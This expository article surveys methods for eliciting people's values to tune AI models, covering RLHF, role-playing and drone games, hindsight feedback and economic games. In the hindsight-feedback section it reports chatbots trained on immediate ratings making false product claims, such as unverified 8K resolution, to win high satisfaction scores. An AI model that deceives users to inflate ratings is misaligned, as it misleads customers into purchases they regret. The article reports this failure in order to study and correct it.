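# Eliciting individuals' values through simulations, games and dialogue for tuning AI models

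## What it means to elicit a person's values for tuning a model

Value elicitation is any procedure that gets a person to reveal or state what they value. Environmental economists use it to put a price on wetlands and clean water, doctors use it to help patients choose between treatments, and AI developers use it to decide how a model should behave. In AI, the procedure produces a value record, which may be a list of choices, a few numbers, a transcript or a written summary. Developers then tune a model, which means changing its behaviour to fit the record, either by training its weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) or by adding the record to the text it receives.

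Most elicitation for AI models uses ratings, and social scientists have long relied on questionnaires. Researchers have also tried simulated scenarios, tasks from game theory, and conversations in text, voice and images. With any of these methods, the recorded values may differ from those the person holds, and the tuned model may not follow the person's values even when they were recorded accurately.

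### Standard preference training

In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two outputs that a model gave to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that gives every output a score, so that the outputs people picked tend to score higher. Finally they train the original model to produce high-scoring outputs. The link between scores and picks is normally the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons:

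$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two outputs. If A scores 1.1 points more than B, then $e^{-1.1}$ is about 0.33, and the chance that a person prefers A is 1/1.33, or 75%. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), drops the separate reward model but still trains on such preference data.

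Now suppose that 400 people compare A with B, and 300 of them pick A. The best-fitting difference is again 1.1, the same as for one person who picked A three times out of four. The number is therefore the same whether one person wavers or a quarter of a group firmly disagrees with the rest. Training on the group's choices pushes the model towards A for everyone, including the 100 people who picked B. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) starts from the problem that a single reward model fitted to pooled feedback can suppress minority preferences.

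Besides what is lost in pooling, a comparison between two replies loses the person's reason for choosing. Suppose an assistant program handles a woman's mail and calendar, and her manager writes to ask why she can't make Thursday's meeting. One draft reply mentions a hospital appointment, and the other says only that she is unavailable. She picks the second. She may think her health is nobody's business at work, she may be up for promotion and not want to look ill, or she may just like short emails. These motives lead to different replies when her sister asks the same thing, but the comparison doesn't record which one she had. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) describes the general difficulty, that several rankings of a person's values can explain one choice, and proposes asking people for their motives.

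More comparisons might in principle reveal the pattern in her answers. But *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that there are infinitely many possible comparisons, so somebody has to choose the few worth asking, and that choice already requires a theory of what values are and how they fit together. For example, a designer who thinks to show her the sister's message and then the pharmacist's has already guessed that it matters who is asking.

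Context can also reverse how a person ranks two values, even if the person hasn't changed their mind. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who generally puts freedom above safety but puts safety first during a pandemic. If a reward model receives only the two options, with no information about the pandemic, this person's choices will appear inconsistent.

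### Values, and three senses of preference

A value here means a lasting view of what matters that guides a person's choices in many situations. This is close to how the psychologists Milton Rokeach and Shalom Schwartz use the term. *ValuesML*, a project on detecting values in political texts, follows them in treating values as enduring beliefs about what is desirable. A preference is narrower and ranks particular options, such as one draft email above another.

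*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), drawing on the philosopher Charles Taylor, restricts values to criteria that a person uses in choosing and that are not merely a means to something else. Under this definition, someone who hides a hospital visit to protect a promotion doesn't express a value of privacy, although they click the same option as someone who does.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are informative about values. They conclude that preferences can serve as proxies for values but shouldn't themselves be the target of alignment. Comparison data can still be used under this view, as long as matching it isn't the goal.

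Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from choices with real consequences for the chooser, from stated preferences, which people report in words or express through hypothetical choices. *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation* (Carson and Czajkowski) distinguishes purchases in actual markets from choices in a survey. A common criticism of survey choices is that they capture what people intend to do rather than what they do. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1993) reports this criticism among several others.

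*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces preference training to revealed preference theory, which holds that an observer can infer an agent's values or goals from its behaviour. That is fair as intellectual history, but a paid rater who picks the better of two emails will never send either, and gains or loses nothing by the choice. By economists' own standard, most of this data consists of stated preferences, so the old complaint about surveys applies to it too. A user who chooses between two answers to her own question gives somewhat better evidence of her values, because the answer affects her.

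Both terms suggest that the preference existed before anyone asked. A constructed preference, by contrast, is one a person forms while being asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The construction of preference* (1995), drew the idea from experiments in which logically equivalent ways of asking produced systematically different answers. Rational choice theory requires the answers to be the same.

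The price people put on their personal data, for example, can depend on how it is measured. *Unpacking privacy*, a study of how people value data protection, describes an experiment in which Benndorf and Normann measured how much people wanted for their personal information, using both an auction-style procedure and a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The two methods were meant to measure the same quantity but gave significantly different values. An entry such as "this user values her data at €20" in a value record therefore reflects the procedure as well as the user. The difference doesn't prove that the participants had no prior view, because some may have misunderstood the auction.

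### How much is there to find?

In the 1991 paper "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?", Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who works on judgment and decisions, compared fields that elicit values, including survey research, economics and behavioural decision theory. He thought they disagreed over method because they made different assumptions about what people have in their heads before the questioning starts. He sorted these assumptions into three philosophies.

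Under the philosophy of articulated values, people already hold an answer to nearly any question that an investigator can put clearly. The investigator's job is to word the question well and avoid influencing the answer. *Knowing What You Want* (1980), an earlier paper by Fischhoff, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, called something like this an article of faith among researchers, who assumed that their procedures recorded existing feelings without changing them. Preference training fits this philosophy well, because a rater who picks one of two outputs within a few seconds can only be reporting a view that needs no working out.

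The philosophy of basic values, by contrast, holds that people have a few general values, and settled answers only to questions they have met often enough to think through. For any other question, they must derive an answer from those values on the spot, and they may do it badly. This makes the derivation part of elicitation. *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods* (Fischhoff, 2006) lists it as a separate task for the respondent, after understanding the question and before expressing an answer.

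Fischhoff put the philosophy of partial perspectives between these two. It holds that people have stable, moderately complex views that are good enough for everyday matters, but that each view covers only one side of an unfamiliar issue. A question may bring one side to mind and not the others. The woman with the assistant might judge a request for her location as an employee who dislikes surveillance, or as a daughter who wants her family to find her in an emergency. Neither answer is false, but an investigator who stops after the first will miss part of what she values.

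An investigator who assumes that a person has articulated values when she has only basic ones will mistake an improvised answer for a settled conviction. The opposite error is to assume that she has only basic values when she holds a firm view. The investigator may then talk her out of that view while trying to help her reason, and end up recording their own suggestions instead.

Each philosophy seems likely to be right about some questions. The woman has probably dealt with a nosy manager before and knows what she wants. But she has probably never considered whether the assistant may let an insurer's software read her step count in return for a discount. No single procedure suits both questions, so an elicitation tool that asks them in the same format will get one wrong, with no sign of the error in the data.

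### One question, three methods

Simulated scenarios, economic games and dialogue differ in what the person has to do, and so in what ends up in the record.

A scenario puts a person in a concrete situation or has her judge how an agent behaves in one. She might play through a week in which her manager, her sister, a pharmacist and a travel company each ask the assistant for something, and approve or block every reply. This produces a list of her decisions and the circumstances of each. The detail matters because people fill in whatever is missing. Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick (1999), in *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment*, observe that people add features to a stylised question until it becomes real enough to answer, and ignore features of a rich real-world choice until it becomes manageable. If a questionnaire asks "May the assistant share your health data?", one respondent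 may picture her doctor and another an advertiser. A scenario names the recipient, although people can still overlook the name.

An economic game has fixed rules and payoffs, and the choice affects the money of the chooser and of others. Suppose the woman can let the assistant sell a colleague's contact details. She would gain €4 and the colleague would lose €6, in real money. A simple model of her choice adds the two amounts, with a weight $w$ on the other person's:

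$$u = x_{\text{self}} + w \, x_{\text{other}}$$

Selling is worth $4 - 6w$ to her and refusing is worth zero, so if she refuses, $w$ must be at least 4/6, or about 0.67. A few more rounds with other amounts narrow the range. The record here is a parameter that measures her social preference, meaning the weight she gives to other people's outcomes and to fairness. It is compact, and producing it cost her something. It also assumes that she refused for the sake of the colleague's money. If she refused because she detests advertisers, the figure of 0.67 is precise but measures something else. Even a correct weight may not be a value in the sense above. *One and the same?*, a study of the two traditions, compares economic preferences such as altruism and trust with values, which it describes as abstract principles and goals in life, and treats the similarity between them as an open research question.

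In a dialogue, an interviewer, human or language model, asks her why she blocked the reply to her manager. She says work has no claim on her medical history. Asked about her sister, she says her sister can know everything. Her two answers reveal a rule (it depends on who is entitled to know) that would have taken longer to infer from a list of approvals. Liscio and colleagues recommend pairing actions with justifications in this way. They distrust direct questions about values, which often yield incomplete and hypothetical answers, but they also think values are too deeply implicit in behaviour for anyone to infer them from actions alone. Some dialogues only collect reasons the person already has, whereas a reflective dialogue is meant to help her form them. In both kinds, she can say that work has no claim on her medical history without having to give anything up for it.

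### From the record to the model

The simplest way to use a record is to place it in the model's input. Each time the assistant drafts a reply, it receives the woman's transcript or a summary such as "give no health reasons to people at work; tell my sister anything". The model needs no further training, and she can read the summary and correct it. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*. They turned answers to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, into plain statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". They then gave a language model 50 to 200 statements from one respondent and had it predict that respondent's answers to other questions. The method's success depends on how well the model applies the text to cases the text doesn't mention.

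A personal reward model replaces the pooled one in RLHF. The assistant produces candidate replies, the reward model scores them as this one person would, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more frequent. The obstacle is a lack of data, because a pooled reward model can learn from thousands of raters while a personal one has a single rater with limited patience. Blair and colleagues get around this by using a language model as the reward model. They give it the person's whole dialogue and a description of some new behaviour. In their first study, the behaviour was the movements of an agent picking apples on a small grid. The model computes probabilities for the labels "respectful" and "disrespectful", and the reward is 1 if "respectful" is more probable and 0 otherwise. So this reward model itself relies on a record in its input. Its scores are also coarser than Bradley-Terry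 scores, because two acceptable replies both get 1 even if the person would much prefer one of them.

In supervised training, a person or, often, another model writes example situations with the responses that the record implies, and developers train the assistant to reproduce those responses. If the writer misreads the record, the assistant learns the error, and the person whose values were recorded can't see it in the weights. Jiang and colleagues avoided that risk by building their examples directly from survey answers. Each example contained some of one respondent's statements, the possible answers to one further question, and the answer the respondent gave. On the coarser of their two answer formats, training raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 54% to about 74%. This made one model better at predicting anybody's answers from their record, but did not train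 it to behave as a particular person would want.

### Held-out accuracy

The usual measure of success is held-out accuracy, the share of a person's decisions that a model predicts correctly, counting only decisions that were not used to build the value record. If the woman judges 50 more replies after her dialogue and the model correctly predicts 40 of her judgments, held-out accuracy is 80%. If the test reused decisions from the record, a model could score perfectly by repeating her recorded decisions.

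The figure means little without a cruder method's score for comparison. Jiang and colleagues report enough comparisons to show how much they matter. All the figures below are for the coarser answer format. GPT-4o is an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Basis for the prediction | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, given only demographic facts | 60.3% |
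| GPT-4o, given 50 of the person's statements | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, given 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% |
| The most common answer among all other respondents | 65.0% |
| The most common answer among the respondents most similar to the person | 73.7% |

Giving GPT-4o two hundred of a person's own statements raised its accuracy by about nine points, but it still did slightly worse than a rule that ignores the person and gives the majority's answer. The comparison is a little unfair, since GPT-4o had no access to the tallies of other people's answers, and current models may well do better. Still, anyone who saw only the 63.5% might have concluded that the model had understood something about the individual.

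Lopsided answers can also make a model look better than it is. If the woman approves 45 of the 50 replies, a model that approves everything scores 90%. Blair and colleagues' first study therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each label and would give that model 50%. The person's own test-retest agreement (how often she gives the same answer to the same question at a later time) also limits how accurate a model can be, because no model can reliably predict a judgment that she makes differently from one week to the next.

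The kind of decision held out for testing matters as much as the score. Jiang and colleagues held out survey answers, so their figures measure how well a model predicts stated views. A model that correctly predicts the woman's survey answers about privacy may still write to her manager about the hospital, and only a test on replies of that sort would reveal the problem.

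## The view that values show in what people do in a concrete situation

Some researchers think a woman's views on privacy show in how she responds when a particular person wants particular information from her. They think asking her whether she values her privacy reveals very little, because she will probably say yes. Simulations let an investigator set up situations in which she has to respond, instead of waiting for them to occur.

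### The Moral Machine

The best-known simulation of moral choice is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that a team at MIT reported in 2018. In each scenario, a self-driving car cannot avoid an accident, and the visitor chooses whether it stays on course or swerves. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) lists nine things that vary between scenarios: whether the car has to intervene, whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and the age, gender, social status, fitness, number and species of the possible victims (some are pets).

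An advantage of the Moral Machine is that it forces visitors to choose who dies, whereas someone in an interview can simply say that all lives matter equally. The task was also quick enough to collect 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which tested fine-tuned language models on the same kind of dilemma, notes that the human answers differed substantially between cultures.

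Those numbers are much less useful for finding out what one visitor values. Suppose she spares a girl who is crossing legally and lets the car hit an old man who isn't. She might have chosen based on age, gender or who was obeying traffic law. Averaging over millions of choices separates these factors for a whole country, but separating them for one person would require her to judge a great many scenarios.

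A more basic objection is that the cases are unrealistic and lack detail. The visitor knows for certain who will die under each option, which no driver does. She can't brake, shout or ask anyone, and her choice has no consequences for her or the people she spares. The victims have an age and a fitness level but no history. Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick observed that people fill in such gaps for themselves. Two visitors may therefore disagree only because they imagined different crashes.

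It is also unclear what position a visitor is answering from. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* describes a free-rider problem with self-driving cars, in which the best collective outcome is for most people to have cars that minimise total harm, but individual buyers have reasons to get a different kind. A visitor who clicks on one outcome as an onlooker may want another as the passenger who paid for the car.

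The bare scenarios can be defended as good experimental design, because removing everything else shows whether age matters. This works if people give age the same weight in every situation. If the weight depends on the situation, the scenarios leave out the details that determine it.

### Why a situation might reveal more than a question

The case for richer situations starts from the idea that much of what people value is tacit. Most adults know how close to stand to a stranger, but few could write down the distance. In *Beyond Value Elicitation*, De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) think moral values are often tacit in this way. They draw on the anthropologist Arthur Kleinman, who described moral life as taking shape in a "local moral world", where particular goods and responsibilities are at stake for particular people. On this account, values often stay unspoken until a person runs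 into uncertainty or conflict, so an investigator who wants to see them has to create situations that involve one or the other.

Deshmukh, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Serious Games for Ethical Preference Elicitation*, add that ethical preferences may differ between contexts and change over time. They cite earlier research to argue that questionnaires are inaccurate because people aren't fully aware of their own preferences.

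*On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (2024) suggests how a person's values can last even though their behaviour changes with the situation. It treats soft-ethics preferences as dispositions that features of a situation may trigger. Soft ethics is the philosopher Luciano Floridi's term for the part of ethics that goes beyond what the law requires. A glass is fragile even while it sits on a shelf, but you learn how fragile by knocking it. Each scenario in the paper has a setting and a problem. In one, someone is about to leave the post office when the machine that manages the queue breaks down. Her disposition can be stable even if she stays to help on one day and leaves on another, provided that the two days differ in some feature she responds to.

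Situations also bring values into conflict. A person can rate honesty and kindness equally high on a list without noticing any tension, but when a friend asks what she thinks of his novel, she may have to be less honest or less kind. Other characters matter for a similar reason. They argue back, plead or turn out to be lying, and she has to respond before she knows whether to believe them.

The argument's first step, that context changes what people think of an act, is plausible. *Eliciting Personal Values through Isolation Questioning* (Mendez, 2023), a bachelor's thesis with 15 participants in its main test, found that people rated healthy choices such as drinking water lower when a context such as a party was added. But these participants were filling in a rating scale on a screen, and mentioning the party was enough to change their answers. Context-dependence is therefore a reason to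 specify the context, which a well-written question can also do. The view needs the further claim that acting in a situation brings out something that a detailed question about the same situation would miss.

### A role-playing game about privacy

De Ninno and colleagues built their study around that further claim. They recruited five women and five men, aged 21 to 66, and split them into two groups to play a tabletop role-playing game about digital privacy. In these games the players go through a story by talking, while a game master describes the scenes, speaks for the other characters and decides what follows from each action. In this study the players acted as themselves, one of the researchers was the game master for both groups, and nobody could win or lose.

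The story was about a phishing scam and had eight scenarios and a finale. In the fifth, the players leave a building and meet a concierge who wants help setting up a Google account and a secure password. They can help him properly, rush through it or refuse. They don't know that he has a useful lead, a link to a forum for victims of similar scams, which he shares only if they earn his trust. Impatience, sympathy, suspicion and the other players' opinions can all affect the choice. One group took just over two hours and the other just under an hour and a half.

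The researchers collected much more than a list of choices. Each player described themselves beforehand and kept a diary during play, noting what they decided, why, and whether they disagreed with the group. Players could consult ChatGPT when they didn't understand something, and the researchers kept those prompts as evidence of what each person found difficult. They also recorded the session, took notes, and held a group discussion afterwards in which players compared the game with their own lives. A language model sorted all this into tables for each player, which the researchers checked.

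Next, GPT-4o turned each player's tables into a profile of several paragraphs. The researchers had given it an overview of two schools of anthropology, a glossary and a description of the game. They told it to write as an anthropologist, look for recurring patterns and moments of tension, and avoid statements of the form "the user is X". The profile of player G05 describes someone who knows the risks of sharing personal data but gives in to urgency and to the other players. G05 let the group talk them into sharing an email address, refused to give credit card details, and used public Wi-Fi but later decided this was a mistake.

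The best evidence for the view comes from gaps between how players described themselves and how they acted. Some players who had described themselves as cautious took risks in the game and noticed the mismatch only afterwards. The game also revealed facts that nobody had thought to ask about. A player labelled G02 refused to report a phishing attempt to the police and attributed this to an earlier experience of institutional neglect. A questionnaire could have covered trust in the police only if its designer had guessed that it would matter.

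The same records also contain reasons for doubt. G02 shared an email address early on, partly to find out "what would happen next". That is sensible in a story, but it is weak evidence of how G02 treats email addresses outside the game. Such curiosity could explain some of the gap between players' careful self-descriptions and their careless play. Group pressure is another problem, because the players negotiated most decisions together. The diaries help because players could record objections to what the group did, but G04, who tended to defer to the others, may have had objections and not written them down.

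### Testing the profiles

A few days after the game, the players answered ten new yes/no questions about privacy. The first was whether they would scan a QR code offering half off their next purchase if they saw it on a flyer as they were about to enter a café. GPT had drafted the questions from the game's design documents, and the researchers edited them. GPT-4o then predicted each player's answers from the profile.

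To see how much the anthropology contributed, De Ninno and colleagues ran two other versions of the model. Every version had the player's tables.

| Version | What it had besides the tables | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Base GPT | Nothing | 51% |
| GPT without anthropology | A description of the game | 68% |
| GPT with anthropology | A description of the game, anthropological materials and instructions | 81% |

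Random guessing on yes/no questions gives 50%, so base GPT gained almost nothing from hours of play. That is surprising given how much the tables contained. A description of the game added 17 points, perhaps just because the model could now tell what the notes referred to. The anthropological framing added another 13.

Ten players answering ten questions each gives 100 predictions, so the 13-point gap is a difference of 13 answers. If the predictions were independent, the 95% margin of error on the 81% score would be about eight points either way. The true margin is wider, because a model that misjudges one player is likely to get several of that player's answers wrong. The framing may well have helped, but a second group of ten players could produce a noticeably different gap.

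The comparison also leaves out a baseline that assigns every player the group's most common answer. That baseline mattered a lot in the survey test by Jiang and colleagues.

Because all three versions had the full tables, the scores can't show how much the stories and reasons around a choice added to the choice itself. A fourth version, given only each player's decisions, would have tested that.

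One failure involved G08, a former law enforcement officer who spoke with confidence and often swayed the group, but left the decision to others when the situation was uncertain. The game therefore never tested what G08 knew. In the questionnaire, G08 agreed to scan a QR code outside a bar without checking where it came from. Base GPT got four of G08's ten answers right, and the other two versions got six. Watching someone act is supposed to correct for how they describe themselves, but it didn't in this case because a confident person in a group can avoid acting.

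Another difficulty is that the models were predicting stated preferences. Players ticked "yes" or "no" on a form about an imagined case, such as standing outside a café with a phone, and De Ninno and colleagues treated these answers as the truth. Yet they built the game because people have trouble putting their values into words. If G05 can give careful answers on a form but behave carelessly under pressure, a model that predicts the answers correctly may have learned only how G05 describes their values. The study doesn't measure what players do with their own data, and whether simulated choices match real ones is a separate question.

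The researchers also didn't interview a comparison group for two hours and give GPT-4o those transcripts. The 81% therefore shows that a record of play, properly explained, can contain information about a person, but not that playing produced more information than talking would have.

### The rescue drone

The role-playing game needs one person to run it and several more to play it. Deshmukh and colleagues, at the University of Southampton, built a computer game for a single player, who flies a drone over a city and puts out fires in buildings. Occasionally the player faces one of three dilemmas, each representing a school of ethics.

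The scenario for utilitarianism, which judges actions by total benefit, has two buildings burning at once, one with many people inside and one with few. In the scenario for deontology, the ethics of rules and duties, the fire is in a restricted area such as an airport or dock, and the player decides whether to enter. In the scenario for virtue ethics, people need rescuing from a place that is dangerous for the drone, such as a building that stores fireworks, and going in counts as bravery. At the end, the program estimates how closely the player's responses fit each school and shows the player the result.

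Compared with the Moral Machine, this game adds movement and a role for the player. CCAIS's *Best Demo Award at AAMAS 2025* (2025), an announcement by the Southampton group behind the game, describes players as making real-time decisions that reflect their ethical values. The game won the award for best demonstration at AAMAS, a leading conference on multiagent systems.

It is much less certain that the decisions reflect those values. A player who flies to the fuller building may be a utilitarian, but most people who believe in duties would do the same if no duty stood in the way. A player who enters the airport might think rules matter less than lives, or might assume that every airport lets rescue services in. Willingness to risk a drone is an odd measure of bravery, since the player is sitting safely at a desk and could just as well be indifferent to equipment. The Moral Machine has the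 same ambiguities. De Ninno and colleagues' complaint about fixed categories also applies, since the designers decided what each choice would mean before anyone played.

The designers could resolve some of this by varying the number of people, the danger and the rule independently, and by asking players afterwards why they flew where they did. There is little evidence so far. In their 2025 paper, Deshmukh and colleagues list validation with real users and a comparison with questionnaires as next steps. They also suggest that drones could learn by observing the player's actions. CCAIS's *Ethical Alignment of AI Systems* (2025) places the game within a larger plan to elicit individual preferences, combine them, and then make a system follow the result. An error in the preferences inferred from the game would carry through to each later stage.

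### Feedback after the outcome

Standard preference training leaves out what happens next, which both games at least try to supply. A rater scores a chatbot's advice before anybody has acted on it. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing the evaluator a simulated outcome first.

Their main example is an online shop. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, preferably a cheap one, and can choose between three sets. The chatbot can see the specifications and the customer can't. One round of hindsight feedback goes as follows:

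1. The customer asks the chatbot about the televisions and gets its advice.
2. The customer buys one of them, or nothing.
3. A world model, here a language model that predicts what follows from an action, produces the outcome. For example, the customer learns that the new television doesn't have 8K resolution.
4. The evaluator, who now knows the outcome, compares this shop's service with another's and picks the better one.
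5. The developers train the chatbot on many such comparisons, with the same algorithms as in ordinary RLHF.

Ordinary feedback skips the third step. The evaluator then has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the guess rests largely on what the chatbot said. In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback estimate these quantities:

$$V_{\text{before}} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{after}} = \sum_s p(s)\,U(s)$$

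Here $s$ is a possible state of the world, such as "this set has 8K", and $U(s)$ is how good the purchase is for the customer in that state. The customer's belief after the conversation is $b(s)$, and $p(s)$ is the world model's probability, which it can compute without the conversation.

In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback told a customer that a $1,010 set had 8K resolution, although its listing didn't specify any resolution. Suppose the purchase is worth 1 if the claim is true and −1 if it's false. A customer who is 90% sure of the claim expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and gives a good rating. If only one in ten sets with no listed resolution has 8K, the purchase is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average. Training on the value the customer expects rewards the chatbot for raising the customer's confidence, which false claims can easily do. Training on the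 average actual value doesn't reward this, because nothing the chatbot says can change how likely the set is to have 8K. The world model can be somewhat wrong, as long as its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

Liang and colleagues showed the effect with simulated customers. They measured true utility as −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. When they trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on immediate feedback, its satisfaction ratings reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility ended at −0.71. With hindsight feedback, ratings were lower, at 0.41, and true utility was 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot itself served as the world model.

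They then tested the idea with 200 people recruited online, using chatbots based on the newer Llama-3-8B. Each participant received a shopping requirement and talked to one of two chatbots, without knowing the products' hidden features. Participants rated the service immediately after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

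| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so anyone who collected only those would have judged the two chatbots equally good, even though one left most of its buyers wanting to return what they had bought. This is good evidence that when you ask people affects what you learn, at least where they depend on the model for the facts.

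Evaluators can still miss problems in hindsight. Liang and colleagues mostly used partial hindsight, in which the evaluator learns only about the chosen product. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the hindsight-trained chatbot recommended a $950 machine as the only one that qualified, although a $770 machine also had them. The customer got what they asked for and could not know they had overpaid. An evaluator with full hindsight, who learns about all the products, would see this, but nobody has full hindsight outside a simulation.

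The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that when an evaluator sees only $N$ steps ahead, the estimated difference between two ways of behaving is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst possible rewards in a single step, and $\gamma$ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible difference is 10. The error after ten steps can still be as much as 3.1, and after fifty it is below 0.05. A television disappoints its owner on the first evening, so a short simulation will do. If an assistant tells an employer about an illness, the effects may take years to appear.

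RLHS is unfinished as a way of eliciting a person's values, though. Participants didn't bring their own values, because the researchers told them what to want. The training feedback came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, playing the customer. Liang and colleagues compared the model with people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants for each, and its preferred shop matched the majority's every time. That supports using the model to simulate a typical shopper, but not a particular person. They leave simulations fitted to individual users for future work.

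Applying hindsight to moral choices would be harder than personalising the shop. Suppose the assistant that answers the woman's mail drafts a reply telling her manager about the hospital appointment. A simulator could show her a sympathetic manager and a lighter week, or a promotion that goes to someone else. Both are plausible, and she might approve the draft after seeing the first and reject it after seeing the second. Her answer would depend partly on which future the simulator happened to produce. The shop largely avoids this problem, because whether the television has 8K resolution can be checked in its specifications.

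## The view that values show when a choice has a cost

Player G02 gave away an email address in the role-playing game partly to see what would happen next, and lost nothing by doing so. Visitors to the Moral Machine and pilots of the rescue drone also had nothing to lose. Many economists distrust such choices because a person can pick the answer that makes her look good or makes a better story. They prefer to attach money to the choice.

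### The case for a price

If an interviewer asks the woman with the mail assistant whether her colleagues' privacy matters to her, she will say yes, but so will people who would sell a colleague's phone number for a few euros. Suppose she can actually sell a colleague's number, and the offers rise. If she refuses €4 and €10 but accepts €25, protecting the colleague is worth between €10 and €25 to her. The statement "I care a lot about privacy" gives no such range, and two people who both make it may value privacy very differently.

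Values are also harder to fake when acting on them means giving something up. Anyone can claim to be generous, but someone who isn't will soon tire of making sacrifices to support the claim. For this reason, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) count choices in economic games as revealed preferences in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*.

Games also give researchers control over the situation. Players usually stay anonymous and meet only once, so a kind act can't earn a reputation or a favour in return. Everyone faces the same options and payoffs, whereas one of the role-playing groups spent half an hour longer in its story than the other. Each game produces a few numbers, which a developer can put into a formula for scoring a model's behaviour without anyone having to interpret a transcript.

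### Four games and a slider

In the dictator game, one player receives €10 and decides how much of it to give to another player, who has no say and can't retaliate. The dictator therefore has no strategic reason to share. If she gives €3 anyway, her choice is usually interpreted as altruism.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither of them gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so a rejection shows that she will give up that money to refuse an unfair deal. The proposer's choice is harder to interpret, because a generous offer may reflect a concern for fairness or a fear of rejection.

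In the trust game, an investor decides whether to send money to a trustee, and the experimenter increases any amount sent. If the investor sends €10 and the experimenter triples it, the trustee can return €15, leaving both better off, or keep all €30. Returning money suggests reciprocity. Sending it depends on what the investor expects from the trustee and how she feels about risk, as well as any kindness. Some researchers therefore add a game that measures only attitudes to risk, such as the bomb game. A participant decides how many of 100 boxes to open and earns more for each one, but gets nothing if any of them contains the bomb. Opening 50 gives the highest average winnings. Someone who opens 15 boxes and never invests in the trust game may be cautious rather than distrustful.

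In a public-goods game, each member of a group chooses how much money to put into a common pot. Suppose four players have €10 each, and the experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among them. For each euro a player contributes, all four players get 50 cents, so she loses 50 cents and the other three gain €1.50 between them. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with €20, but someone who contributes nothing while the others give all they have ends up with €25. If the experimenter quadrupled the pot instead, a player would get back every euro she contributed, so her contribution wouldn't show what she is willing to give up.

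The social value orientation slider removes the interaction. A participant makes six choices, each from a line of nine ways to divide money between herself and a stranger. At one end of a line she might get 100 and the stranger 50, and at the other end the reverse. Researchers average the amounts she took and the amounts she gave, and turn the two averages into an angle:

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{a}_{\text{other}} - 50}{\bar{a}_{\text{self}} - 50}\right)$$

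If she takes 80 on average and gives 70, the angle is arctan(20/30), or about 34°. Someone who always takes the most she can, and is generous only when she loses nothing by it, averages 92.5 for herself and 55.8 for the stranger, an angle of about 8°. By the usual cut-offs, angles from about 22° to 57° are prosocial and those from about −12° to 22° are individualistic. Angles above 57° are altruistic. Angles below −12° are competitive, meaning that the person will accept less for herself to leave the stranger with less.

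The slider is quick, and since the stranger does nothing, the participant's expectations about other people can't affect the answer. But the angle can't distinguish a person who wants equal shares from one who wants the largest total, because their angles can differ by only a few degrees.

### Turning choices into parameters

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt treated inequality as a cost in its own right. In their model of 1999, a player's utility is her own money minus a penalty for any gap between her and the other player:

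$$u = x_{\text{self}} - \alpha \max(x_{\text{other}} - x_{\text{self}},\, 0) - \beta \max(x_{\text{self}} - x_{\text{other}},\, 0)$$

The parameter $\alpha$ measures envy, the dislike of having less than the other player, and $\beta$ measures guilt, the dislike of having more. Only one penalty applies at a time.

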